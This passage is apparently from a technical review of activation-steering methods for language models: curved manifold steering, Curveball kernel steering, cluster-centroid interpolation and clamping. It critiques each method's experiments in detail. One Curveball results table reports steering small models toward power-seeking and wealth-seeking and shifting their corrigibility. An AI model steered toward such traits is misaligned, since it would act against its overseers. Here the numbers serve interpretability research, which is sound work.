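Bhalla and colleagues looked for such curves in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They filled templates with different values of a concept, producing sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and examined the last token's activations. Days lay on a circle and years on a helix. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it, and geographical coordinates formed a branching tree. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length each formed a line, so a fixed direction may describe these four fairly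 well.

To test whether the model uses this structure, they sorted the activations for a concept into bins and found each bin's centroid. They then chose a series of points along a path from each centroid to the next. For each point, they subtracted the concept's mean activation and added the result to one prompt's activation. The model's word choices changed smoothly, for example from "freezing" to "burning". This shows that position along the path affects the output, but not that the path had to bend, because they didn't compare it with a straight one.

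They mainly asked how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a curve. In the ideal case, which they call capture, the same small group of latents is active everywhere on the curve, and the strengths of those latents give the position. The group needs at most as many latents as the flat space around the curve has dimensions, so two would be enough for a circle. Their theorem gives conditions for capture, but it assumes an idealised encoder. In a ReLU SAE, strengths can't be negative, so two decoder vectors reach only the wedge between them, and covering a whole circle centred on the SAE's constant offset takes at least three.

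The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different stretches of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when the stretches barely overlap, and dilution when they overlap so heavily that many redundant latents are active at each point. A diluted SAE can still reconstruct the activations well, but no compact group of its latents accounts for the curve.

They first tested this on artificial data made by adding four shapes at a time from a set of 48, including circles, spheres and helices. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best when K, the number of active latents, was about 4. For Llama, they trained five types of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and reconstructed each curve from a growing selection of latents. The reconstructions kept improving until the selection had many more latents than the curve needed dimensions, which puts these SAEs in the diluted regime.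 On the curve for calendar years, many latents responded to the last digit and so were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues think this explains why steering with a single latent is often weak or unreliable. If a latent covers only one stretch of a curve, adding its decoder vector to an activation elsewhere on the curve pushes that activation off the curve instead of along it. The days of the week show that this could happen. A latent for years ending in 7 also doesn't specify one year to move to.

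However, they didn't test this explanation. Every vector in their steering experiment ran from the concept's mean activation to a point on the centroid path, and they never steered with a single latent. A direct test would add a latent's decoder vector from many starting points, measure how far each activation ends up from the curve, and check whether that distance predicts failure. The failures could also have a different explanation, since Arad and colleagues found that many latents detect an input without much affecting the output. Each explanation could be true of some latents.

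### Steering along a fitted curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared curved and straight paths. Most of its experiments used layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of question: what day comes k days after another, the equivalent for months and for letters, and how old someone is who is k years older than Alice.

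They averaged the activations over all prompts with the same answer, which gave one centroid for Monday, one for Tuesday, and so on. They did this within the 64 dimensions where the task's activations varied most. Then they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every centroid. For days and months, the curve closes into a loop.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and a little to Thursday and Saturday, so the average output distributions for the seven days also form a loop. They measured the distance between two distributions by taking the square root of each probability and then computing the Euclidean distance between the resulting vectors.

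Distances along the two curves matched closely. Straight-line distances between activations matched the output distances less well, especially for ages. The table also shows how far the outputs were from the natural output curve during steering, and lower values are better.

| Task | Correlation with output distance: along the curve | Correlation with output distance: straight line | Straying on curved path | Straying on straight path |
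|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The steering experiments used up to 50 pairs of values for each task, such as Tuesday and Friday. For each pair, the activation was set to 50 points along a curved path and a straight path between the two centroids, and the outputs were averaged over 16 prompts. On the curved path, probability moved steadily through the values in between. On the straight path, it jumped between values that weren't neighbours, which the paper calls teleportation, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any nearby value. Such a jump suggests that the days differ in more than the two dimensions of a simple circle.

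The straying score adds up, over the 50 points, the distance

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …),

where p is the steered distribution and q is the nearest distribution on the natural curve. Identical distributions have a distance of zero. The straight path scored 2.8 times as high as the curved one on average, but the absolute differences varied a lot. For weekdays, the straight path's average distance was only about 0.019 per point, so most of its outputs must have been close to natural ones. For ages it was about 0.27, a much larger departure.

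Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the natural output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, but the paths it found bent toward the fitted activation curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path, compared with 42% for the straight line. The curve also accounted for more of the variation for months (75% and 32%) and letters (78% and 23%), and by a smaller margin for ages (47% and 24%).

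For every task except weekdays, this search included a small penalty to keep the path about as far from the origin as its endpoints. The penalty was meant to prevent a shortcut through unusually long activations, so unnatural activations can evidently produce natural outputs. It may also have favoured bent paths, because a straight line between the endpoints usually passes closer to the origin than they do, so the weekday result is the cleanest evidence here.

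### Two differences at once

The steering comparison has a confound. Let c₁ and c₂ be the starting and target centroids, let t run from 0 to 1, and let Px be the part of the activation x that lies in the 64-dimensional subspace. In the straight condition, the new activation is

(1 − t)c₁ + t c₂,

which replaces everything in x. In the curved condition it is

s(t) + (x − Px),

where s(t) is a point on the spline. This replaces only the part inside the subspace and keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation. The two conditions therefore differ in the shape of the path and in how much of the activation they overwrite.

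It is unclear which condition this favours. Erasing the part outside the subspace may remove information about the prompt that later layers need, which would make the straight path look worse than it is. But that part may also hold traces of the original answer, and keeping them would put the curved path at a disadvantage. Testing a straight path inside the same 64 dimensions, with the remainder kept, would settle the question. So would comparing the scores at the endpoints, where both paths are at the same centroids within the subspace and any difference must come from the remainder.

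The straight condition isn't additive steering either, although Wurgaft and colleagues call it the standard baseline. Additive steering would give

x + t(c₂ − c₁),

which depends on where x starts. Suppose the prompt's answer is Sunday and we add the vector from Tuesday to Friday. On the idealised circle, the activation ends up outside the circle and nearest to Saturday. In both of their conditions, the same prompt starts at Tuesday's centroid and finishes at Friday's, because the intervention overwrites the part that represents Sunday. Their experiment compares two routes for a replacement intervention and doesn't measure how badly a fixed vector fails.

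The curved path also uses more information, because it passes through the centroid of every intermediate value, while the straight path uses only the two centroids at its ends. A fairer comparison would connect neighbouring centroids with short straight segments, as Bhalla and colleagues did. If this worked as well as the curve, the benefit would come from passing through the centroids in order, and the smoothness of the curve would add little. The route matters for reaching intermediate values or making a gradual change. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Friday" doesn't need a path, because both routes end at Friday's centroid.

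Two further experiments extend the result beyond single curves. In one, the team gave Llama long random walks over a grid of unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain". The model learned from these walks which words were neighbours, and the team fitted a surface to its activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the row with little effect on the column, and moving along the other did the reverse, whereas straight paths again produced jumps.

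The other experiment used a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path between two positions, the predicted frame showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while along the curved path the car moved smoothly uphill. The correlations for this model (0.99 along the curve and 0.06 in a straight line) are less informative than the frames because the team computed the "output" distribution over positions from an activation's distance to points on the activation curve, so the output curve was bound to resemble the activation curve.

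### Moving a predicted average from 300 toward 700

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that does use a fixed vector. It gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and looked at the model's prediction for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the prediction closely matched the distribution that had generated them. For lists with a standard deviation of 100 and means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the average activations for each mean lay along a smooth curve.

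They then tried to move the prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. To steer in a straight line, they added half the difference between the average activations at 700 and at 300 to each activation at 300. The predicted mean could reach 500 this way, but the prediction became much more spread out than it should have been. When they instead followed a spline through the intermediate centroids, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100. They plot these results but don't give a number that summarizes the difference.

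The normal distribution itself doesn't explain the widening. Suppose the score for each number n were exactly the logarithm of its probability. Up to a constant, the average of the scores for means of 300 and 700 is

−[(n − 300)² + (n − 700)²] / (4 × 100²) = −(n − 500)² / (2 × 100²) − 2.

The −2 cancels out in the conversion to probabilities, leaving a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, as intended. If the final activations determined these scores linearly, the straight midpoint would produce exactly this distribution. The widening must therefore come from the model departing from this ideal, perhaps in how it scores numbers far from the mean. A continuous quantity doesn't have to be encoded on a curve, so whether a straight vector works depends on how the network has encoded the quantity.

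The model also makes wide predictions without steering when it changes its estimate. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the input from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its prediction became wider and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. Straight steering moved the activation off the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but the activation may have stayed near the larger surface that covers all combinations of mean and spread. If so, steering had the side effect of changing the spread along with the mean, but it didn't produce a meaningless state.

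A linear probe can identify a value accurately without providing a good steering direction. The paper's probes identified the mean from the activation with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, but steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 also distorted the prediction. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby means, because the direction that separates neighbouring values changes along the curve. Blending probe vectors according to the current mean kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

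They also fitted one curve for the mean and one for the spread, each with the other quantity held fixed, and added the two displacements to predict the activation for a new combination. The predictions missed the true centroids, so a method that steers each concept along its own curve may fail when two concepts interact.

### A vector that depends on the input

The methods so far need a known value for each example. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) try to follow a curve with only two groups of examples, those with a trait and those without. They first map each activation x to new coordinates φ(x), using kernel PCA with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 or 3. Ordinary PCA finds the straight directions in which data vary most. Kernel PCA does the same after implicitly adding products of the coordinates, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, so a straight line in the new coordinates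 can correspond to a curve in the original space.

In the new coordinates, they take the direction û from one group's mean to the other's and add it with strength α. An approximate inverse, written φ⁻¹, converts the result back into an activation. They also add back whatever part of x this round trip would have lost. The whole change to x is

φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αû) − φ⁻¹(φ(x)).

Suppose x is a positive number and φ(x) = x². Adding 5 in the new coordinate moves 2 to √(4 + 5) = 3, but it moves 10 only to √105 ≈ 10.25, so the size of the step depends on the starting point. If φ is a polynomial of degree 1, the step is the same everywhere and the method reduces to ordinary linear steering.

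Raval and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For four behaviours, they measured the largest increase in the probability that the model chose the multiple-choice answer matching the behaviour. For four styles, a judge model scored open-ended replies from 0 to 100, and the table shows the increase in that score.

| Trait | Llama: Curveball | Llama: linear | Phi: Curveball | Phi: linear |
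|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five, and the same in one. That is an advantage on the multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that Curveball consistently outperforms linear steering. For rudeness in Llama, linear steering raised the score more than three times as much as Curveball did.

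It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from curvature. Raval and colleagues estimated curvature by training a second network to compress the activations. They then divided the distance between points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. A network that tripled every distance when decompressing would give a ratio of 3 even for flat data, unless the two distances were first put on the same scale. Ratios above 1 are therefore weak evidence that the activations lie on a curve.

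Their artificial test has a similar problem. They placed two groups on a sphere of radius 10/κ and increased the curvature setting κ from 0.1 to 20. The two methods performed about equally at low curvature, but linear steering did much worse at high curvature. However, the range of steering strengths stayed at 0 to 20 as the sphere shrank. The same push was 200 times as large relative to the sphere at the highest curvature as at the lowest, so overshooting could explain part of the failure.

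Another measurement may be a better guide to when Curveball helps. For each trait, they measured the correlation between how far Curveball moved an activation and how far away its paired example with the trait was. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, the three traits on which Curveball clearly beat linear steering in Llama. For the other five they ranged from −0.42 to 0.14. Linear steering won on four of those in Llama and lost on the fifth, sadness, by only about 4 points. Eight traits are too few to establish a rule, but the check is easy to run and doesn't require estimating curvature.

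Other methods make the vector depend on the input without fitting a curve. Raval and colleagues describe K-Steering (2025) as moving each activation along the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. This direction can differ for every activation, as a circle requires. If the classifier were linear, the direction would be the same everywhere and the method would again add a fixed vector.

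### When a straight vector is enough

A straight vector does well on a short stretch of a curve. If two points on a circle are separated by an angle θ, the chord between them departs from the circle by at most

r(1 − cos(θ/2)),

where r is the radius. For small angles, halving the angle cuts this distance to about a quarter. If the departure is smaller than the ordinary scatter of activations around the curve, later layers probably can't distinguish the chord from the curve. The vector still has to match the stretch it is meant for, however, so this helps only when the starting values are close together.

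Adding a vector also works well when the curve is nearly flat, but a curve can look flat in a plot and still bend enough to matter. Bhalla and colleagues classed age as a line at layer 19, though a line in this sense can be any open curve without branches. Wurgaft and colleagues, using layer 28 and different prompts, found that straight-line distances between ages predicted the outputs poorly. Choosing a method therefore requires comparing straight-line distances with distances along the curve, at the layer and for the prompts that will be used in steering.

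Curved methods also need more information about the concept.

| Method | Data used | What the labels must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | varies; one pair of prompts can be enough | which of two groups each example belongs to |
| Curveball | 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per trait | which of two groups each example belongs to |
| Spline in *The Shape of Beliefs* | number lists with nine different means | the mean behind each list |
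| Manifold Steering | 48 to 909 prompts per question type | the value for each prompt and, except for cycles, the order of the values |

Wurgaft and colleagues could read the order of days and months from the activations, because the centroids formed a clear loop in two dimensions. For letters, ages and the word grid, they supplied the order themselves. They also chose concepts that appear directly in the model's next token. They leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work, and the intermediate values of these concepts, and their order, are much less obvious.

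Bhalla and colleagues offer a possible way to find curves without labels. They record which SAE latents are active together and fit a statistical model that separates direct relationships between latents from indirect ones. Latents on the same curve tend either to be active together or to exclude one another, so strong positive and negative relationships can identify a group. In Llama, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one that tracks uncertainty about scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder vectors did not recover the known curves. Bhalla and colleagues consider their method an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make the groups less distinct.

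## What happens when an activation is moved toward a cluster's centre?

Steering along a fitted curve usually requires labelled values in a known order. Many concepts, such as film genres or organs of the body, have no natural order, and often nobody has labelled examples of them. Clustering requires neither labels nor an order. We can divide a model's activations into clusters, work out afterwards what the activations in each cluster have in common, and steer by moving an activation toward the centre of the cluster we want.

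### A mixture of clusters

Shafran and colleagues find their clusters with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that describes an activation in cluster k as the sum of the centroid μₖ, a displacement Wₖz along the directions in which the cluster spreads, and noise. Each cluster has its own ten directions, but the typical size of the noise is the same for every cluster. Using only ten directions saves storage, because Wₖ has about 41,000 numbers, whereas a full description of one cluster's spread in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would need about 8.4 million.

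Clusters overlap, so the assignment is soft. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from cluster k is

πₖ pₖ(x) / (π₁p₁(x) + π₂p₂(x) + …),

where πₖ is the overall share of activations that belong to cluster k, and pₖ is the cluster's Gaussian density. This takes the cluster's shape into account as well as its distance. For example, suppose that one of two equally common clusters in the plane is centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. The other is round, with a standard deviation of 1, and is centred on (4, 3). The point (4, 0) is nearer to the second centroid, but it belongs to the first cluster with a probability of more than 90%, because it lies in the direction in which that cluster spreads.

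The team trained twelve of these mixtures, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters. Each mixture used 100 million activations from the Pile, a large text collection. The starting centroids came from K-means clustering of 4 million activations. Gradient descent then adjusted the centroids, directions, noise and cluster probabilities to maximise the probability of the observed activations.

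Rotating a cluster's ten directions within the subspace they span doesn't change the cluster's distribution. The data therefore determine the subspace but not the individual directions, so we shouldn't expect each direction to have a meaning of its own.

### Narrow clusters, broad clusters and neighbours

Some clusters are narrow and contain a single word or phrase, such as "in", across many contexts. Others are broad and cover a topic such as films. Shafran and colleagues had a language model label a sample of clusters as narrow or broad, and its labels matched those of three human annotators on all 29 clusters they checked. In Gemma, a larger share of the clusters was narrow when the mixture had more clusters. In Llama, most were broad even with 32,000 clusters. This suggests that Gemma's activations group mainly by token and Llama's more by topic, at least at these layers.

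Even narrow clusters can contain meaningful variation. One cluster in Gemma collects uses of the word "developing". One of its directions promotes "symptoms" and "leukemia", another promotes "countries" and "nations", and a third promotes terms from drug development.

Clusters with nearby centroids tend to have related meanings. In Llama, for example, neighbouring clusters for happiness, surprise and other feelings together cover emotion. A broad concept may therefore have no single centre to steer toward. Steering toward one centroid would produce one emotion, and the average of several centroids might lie outside all the clusters.

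### A different vector for each input

To steer, the team moves the activation x a fraction α of the way toward a centroid μ:

(1 − α)x + αμ = x + α(μ − x).

The right-hand side shows that this still adds a vector, but the vector now depends on x. If we call the new activation x′ and subtract μ, we get

x′ − μ = (1 − α)(x − μ).

Every activation's distance from the centroid therefore shrinks by the same factor, whichever side it starts on.

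In the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, the source activations lay about 80 from the centre of a ball of radius 35, and one fixed vector couldn't bring them inside. Moving each activation 60% of the way to the centre (α = 0.6) leaves it about 0.4 × 80 = 32 away, inside the ball. More generally, if every source lies within a distance D of the centroid and the region contains every point within r of it, any α between 1 − r/D and 1 will move them all into the region. Increasing α up to 1 can't carry an activation out of the other side of the ball, as too long a fixed vector would.

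An activation inside the ball may still differ from the cluster's natural members. Before steering, the mean of the sources is 48 from the centroid, and the sources lie about 64 from their own mean. At α = 0.6, these distances fall to 19.2 and 25.6. Natural members lie about 32 from their mean, so the steered activations are too tightly grouped and off-centre. They are also about 32 from the centroid, as natural members are, so checking only this distance would miss both problems. In this example, moving the source mean to the centroid and halving the spread around it would reproduce the cluster, but we would need to know the mean and spread of both the sources and the target.

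### Differences between inputs shrink too

Interpolation also brings the inputs closer to each other. If we steer two activations x and y toward the same centroid, the difference between them becomes

(1 − α)(x − y).

At α = 0.6, every difference between inputs shrinks to 40% of its original size, including differences unrelated to the target concept.

Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept we want and the second represents the topic of the text. A text about cooking is at (0, 5), one about law is at (0, −5), and the centroid is at (10, 0). Interpolating with α = 0.6 moves the two texts to (6, 2) and (6, −2), whereas adding the fixed vector (6, 0) moves them to (6, 5) and (6, −5). If a later unit detects cooking when the second coordinate exceeds 3, it still detects the cooking text after the addition but not after the interpolation.

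The topic is lost completely only when α is 1, which is full replacement. For any smaller α, we could recover x exactly by subtracting αμ and dividing by 1 − α. But training adapted the later layers to differences of the usual size, and the move multiplies those differences by 1 − α. The model may also recover the topic from earlier tokens, since attention can copy information from any activation that the intervention didn't change.

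### The steering benchmark

Shafran and colleagues compared centroids with SAE latents and difference-of-means vectors. They sampled 250 centroids or latents for each method and layer and had the model continue the words "I think that" eight times at each of about 15 strengths. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well they expressed the target concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. They kept the result at the best strength for each centroid or latent.

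Centroids did better than the SAE and difference of means in most settings. Their median score was roughly double in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although Llama's layer 8 was an exception and lowered the average. Mixtures with more clusters showed no consistent advantage. The gains came from stronger expression of the concept, while fluency was slightly lower on average. At Gemma's later layer, for example, mean fluency was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three mixtures and about 1.00 for the other two methods.

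Asking for the concept in the prompt and steering with ReFT-r1 both did better than the centroids. In Gemma, the centroids matched both methods on concept score but produced less fluent text. ReFT-r1 uses labelled examples to train a single steering direction and adds it to the activation for every input, so its success shows that a fixed direction can work well if it is chosen well.

The benchmark also barely tested interpolation's main advantage, which is that it works from widely scattered starting points. Every continuation began from the same three words, so the starting points differed only later, as the continuations diverged. For a single starting activation x, α(μ − x) is one vector, and adding a fixed vector could do the same thing.

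Some of the gap may also exist because the team chose the SAE latents at random. Arad and colleagues found that many latents have little effect on the output, and a random sample includes many of these.

### Interpolation against addition

A smaller experiment by Shafran and colleagues comes closer to testing the formula. They took 100 centroids from the 32,000-cluster mixture at layer 18 of Gemma and 100 SAE latents from the same layer, and steered with each set in both ways. The table shows the mean final score and standard deviation.

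| Steering target | Interpolation | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Centroids | 0.24 ± 0.20 | 0.124 ± 0.14 |
| SAE latents | 0.177 ± 0.19 | 0.195 ± 0.21 |

They conclude that centroids represent locations, so adding them as if they were directions works poorly. The difference for centroids is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 centroids, the standard errors of the two means are about 0.020 and 0.014, so the gap of 0.116 is nearly five times its standard error. But the scores vary so much that interpolation must have worked poorly for many individual centroids, and even the best average is low on a scale that goes up to 2.

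For SAE latents, the difference between addition and interpolation is 0.018, with a standard error of about 0.028 if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. That is too small a difference to support the paper's description of performance under interpolation as having "degraded sharply". The experiment shows that centroids do better with interpolation, but not that SAE latents do better with addition.

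It also compares interpolation with an unusually poor choice of vector to add. A raw centroid includes the large offset m that all activations share. We can write the input as x = m + a and the centroid as μ = m + c, where c is what distinguishes the cluster. The two formulas then give

interpolation: m + (1 − α)a + αc
addition: (1 + α)m + a + αc.

Interpolation leaves the offset unchanged, but adding the raw centroid enlarges it. When later layers rescale the activation, the larger offset reduces the share left for everything else, including c, the centroid minus the offset. Adding αc would be a fairer test because it is close to adding an ordinary difference of means.

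The strengths weren't matched either. For interpolation toward centroids, the team tried closely spaced fractions from 0.15 to 0.8. For addition, they apparently reused the strengths they had chosen for SAE decoder vectors, from 0.4 to 100. Decoder vectors usually have length 1, whereas the centroids in one of the team's mixtures were on average 108 apart. If a centroid has length 100, the weakest setting adds a vector of length 40, and the next adds one of length 80. Many of the remaining settings would have overwhelmed the original activation, so few of the strengths tested for addition may have been usable.

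Interpolating toward a decoder vector has the opposite problem, because with α = 0.5 and a vector of length 1, the activation shrinks by half and moves only half a unit in the latent's direction. Unless the team first lengthened the vectors, this mostly tests the effect of shrinking activations. Experiments in *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* suggest that an activation's length matters as well as its angle, so a comparison of the two formulas should control for both.

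The experiment covered only one layer of one model and did not include layer 8 of Llama, where centroids had done worst in the main benchmark. It isn't yet a general test for regional features, but it could become one if the offset were removed and the lengths were matched.

### An independent comparison

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, used interpolation for every method except prompting. They studied concepts with many instances, such as animals, countries and days of the week. Each method supplies a set of points that is supposed to represent the concept. They draw a point s at random from this set and replace the activation h with

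(1 − α)h + αs.

For the mixture, they trained their own models with 9,000 clusters. They used labelled examples to find the cluster that best matched each concept and to select SAE latents. A judge model scored the concept, fluency and how well the output followed the original instruction. A fourth score measured the range of instances, so a method that produced only lions would score poorly on the concept of animals. The table gives the harmonic mean of the four scores, averaged over six concepts, with a maximum of 2.

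| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching mixture cluster | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| SAE latents | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Main directions of variation around the concept's mean | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Random directions around the concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
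| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The mixture beat the SAE in two models and lost in the other two. One of the losses was in Llama-3.1-8B, where Shafran and colleagues had found an advantage for centroids. However, they used layer 22, while this comparison used layer 19 of an instruction-tuned version. The two benchmarks also test different things. Shafran and colleagues pick a cluster at random, describe it, and check whether steering matches the description. Appapogu and colleagues start with a concept and look for a cluster that represents it, which is closer to how people would use steering. If animals are spread over several neighbouring clusters, choosing one will miss many of them. The chosen cluster can also be a poor one. For days of the week, it scored 1.55 in Qwen but only 0.32 in Llama.

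In three of the four models, the mixture did worse than a simpler method that takes the mean of labelled examples of the concept and varies it along the few directions in which the examples differ most. Researchers can therefore find a good centre from labelled data without dividing up the whole space.

Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of this method's success to the centre. When they kept the same directions but centred the points on the origin, scores fell in every model. The formula partly explains this, because interpolating toward an s near the origin shrinks the whole activation, including the offset that all natural activations share. Interpolation requires a target in a realistic location even when the concept is directional.

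The results for difference of means are hard to interpret for the same reason. The benchmark draws coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero, so if it does this for a single direction, about half of the samples point away from the concept. Appapogu and colleagues also tried ordinary additive steering with the single-direction methods, but found that the outputs were often limited to a few instances of the concept, which lowers their diversity score. This might not matter to someone who only wants the model to mention an animal.

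Random variation around the concept's mean did nearly as well as the mixture in Gemma-3-1B but scored only between 0.31 and 0.63 in the other three models, which suggests that a centre isn't always enough. However, random noise in thousands of dimensions may itself disrupt a model, so these scores don't show how well the mean would work without noise.

The instruction score partly indicates how much of the input is preserved. The prompt "I think that" contains no instruction, so it can't be used to measure this. Across all outputs, higher concept scores were associated with lower instruction scores. Interpolation would produce this pattern by shrinking the differences between inputs, but strong additive steering can also produce it by pushing a reply off topic.

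### Are the model's variables regional?

Shafran and colleagues also used mixtures for localization, which means finding the part of an activation that holds a given variable. They used two tasks from a public benchmark, RAVEL and MCQA. RAVEL contains facts about places, and its variables are a place's continent, country and language. MCQA contains multiple-choice questions, and its variable is the position of the correct answer. In both tasks, the experimenter replaces selected parts of an activation with the corresponding parts of the activation from another prompt, then checks whether the model's answer changes as intended.

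The table shows accuracy in percent. PCA, the SAE and the mixture each provide a set of parts, and a learned mask selects which parts to swap. DBM applies a learned mask directly to the activation's coordinates, and DAS uses labelled data to learn the best subspace.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
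| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama: answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE on every variable and came close to DAS on most of the RAVEL variables. But these mixtures differ from the ones used for steering. The team trained them on the tasks' own prompts, with 25 to 250 clusters, and reported the best of several settings. The SAEs were trained on general text, which may explain part of the gap between them and the mixtures.

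Shafran and colleagues then restricted the mask to centroids, excluding the directions within clusters. For Gemma, accuracy barely changed on RAVEL (86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country) but fell from 80% to 39% on MCQA. They conclude that the RAVEL variables are mainly regional and that the answer's position depends on variation within regions.

A further control weakens the first conclusion. A single factor model, which has one centre and one set of directions for all activations, scored the same on RAVEL as the mixture. To see how both results can hold, suppose that activations for places in Europe, Asia and Africa form clusters centred on (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). We can identify the continent from an activation's cluster, but also from its two coordinates. Adding (4, 0) to the activation for any European place would move it to the corresponding position in the Asian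 cluster. The centroid test shows that continents differ in their average position, which is also true of directional features, but it doesn't show that the model needs separate regions to represent them.

On MCQA, the single factor model reached only about 35% in both Gemma and Llama, which the team takes as evidence that the answer's position needs local structure. But the single factor model may have had too few directions. It had 25 or 50, the same number as each cluster of the mixture, and the mixture had 100 or more clusters. PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and it scored 77.9% in Gemma, close to the mixture, and 74.3% in Llama, better than the mixture. DAS did better still by choosing a single subspace. The answer's position therefore doesn't seem to require clusters either.

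### Activations that the clusters describe poorly

A mixture model is fitted to its training activations and can be badly wrong about others. Each activation's cluster probabilities must add up to one, so even an activation far from every cluster is assigned to at least one of them. Suppose that two equally common clusters on a line are centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. An activation at 100 belongs to the second cluster with near certainty, although it is 90 standard deviations from that cluster's centre. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this failure and note that adding clusters doesn't guarantee a good fit in regions without training data. The cluster probabilities alone wouldn't reveal the problem, but a large reconstruction error would.

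Interpolation can still move such an activation toward any centroid we choose, because the formula doesn't use the activation's own cluster. But it can't move the activation toward a concept that was too rare in the training text to have its own cluster.

Concepts that occur together cause a different problem. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which studies concepts in vision models, points out that a mixture assigns each activation to one cluster and can't represent a sum of several. Suppose French text adds (4, 0) to an activation and anger adds (0, 4), so an angry French sentence is at (4, 4). In a mixture with clusters centred at (4, 0) and (0, 4), the sentence is equally close to both centroids, and averaging them gives (2, 2). To describe the sentence properly, the mixture would need a third cluster for angry French text, and many more to cover every combination of language and mood. In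 the paper's experiments, the mixture's reconstructions levelled off at an R² of about 0.47, so they accounted for less than half of the variation.

The language-model mixtures compare better with SAEs. In Shafran and colleagues' own figures, the 32,000-cluster mixture had lower reconstruction error than the SAEs at layer 18 of Gemma (4.48 against 4.60) and at layer 8 of Llama (0.004 against 0.023), although they write that SAEs had lower error in every setting. Steering with centroids did worst at that Llama layer, so a mixture can describe a layer's activations accurately without its centroids being good targets for steering.

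## What else can be set or replaced instead of adding a vector?

Moving an activation toward a centroid shrinks every difference between inputs, including the ones we want to keep. Other interventions let us choose which part of the activation to overwrite, from a single number to all of it. Overwriting more gives us more control over where the activation ends up, but also erases more of the information the network had computed about the input.

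### Setting one score

Let u be a vector of length one. Instead of adding a fixed amount of u, we can give every activation the same score α along it:

x + (α − u·x)u.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls this operation clamping. Clamping replaces the activation's component along u with α and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. In the earlier example, no single shift could bring even two of the inputs −3, 0 and 3 into the interval from 4 to 6, but clamping to 5 brings in all three. In the 4,096-dimensional example, clamping would achieve almost nothing because it corrects only one dimension. It also erases differences in the concept's strength, so an activation that already scored 9 drops to 5.

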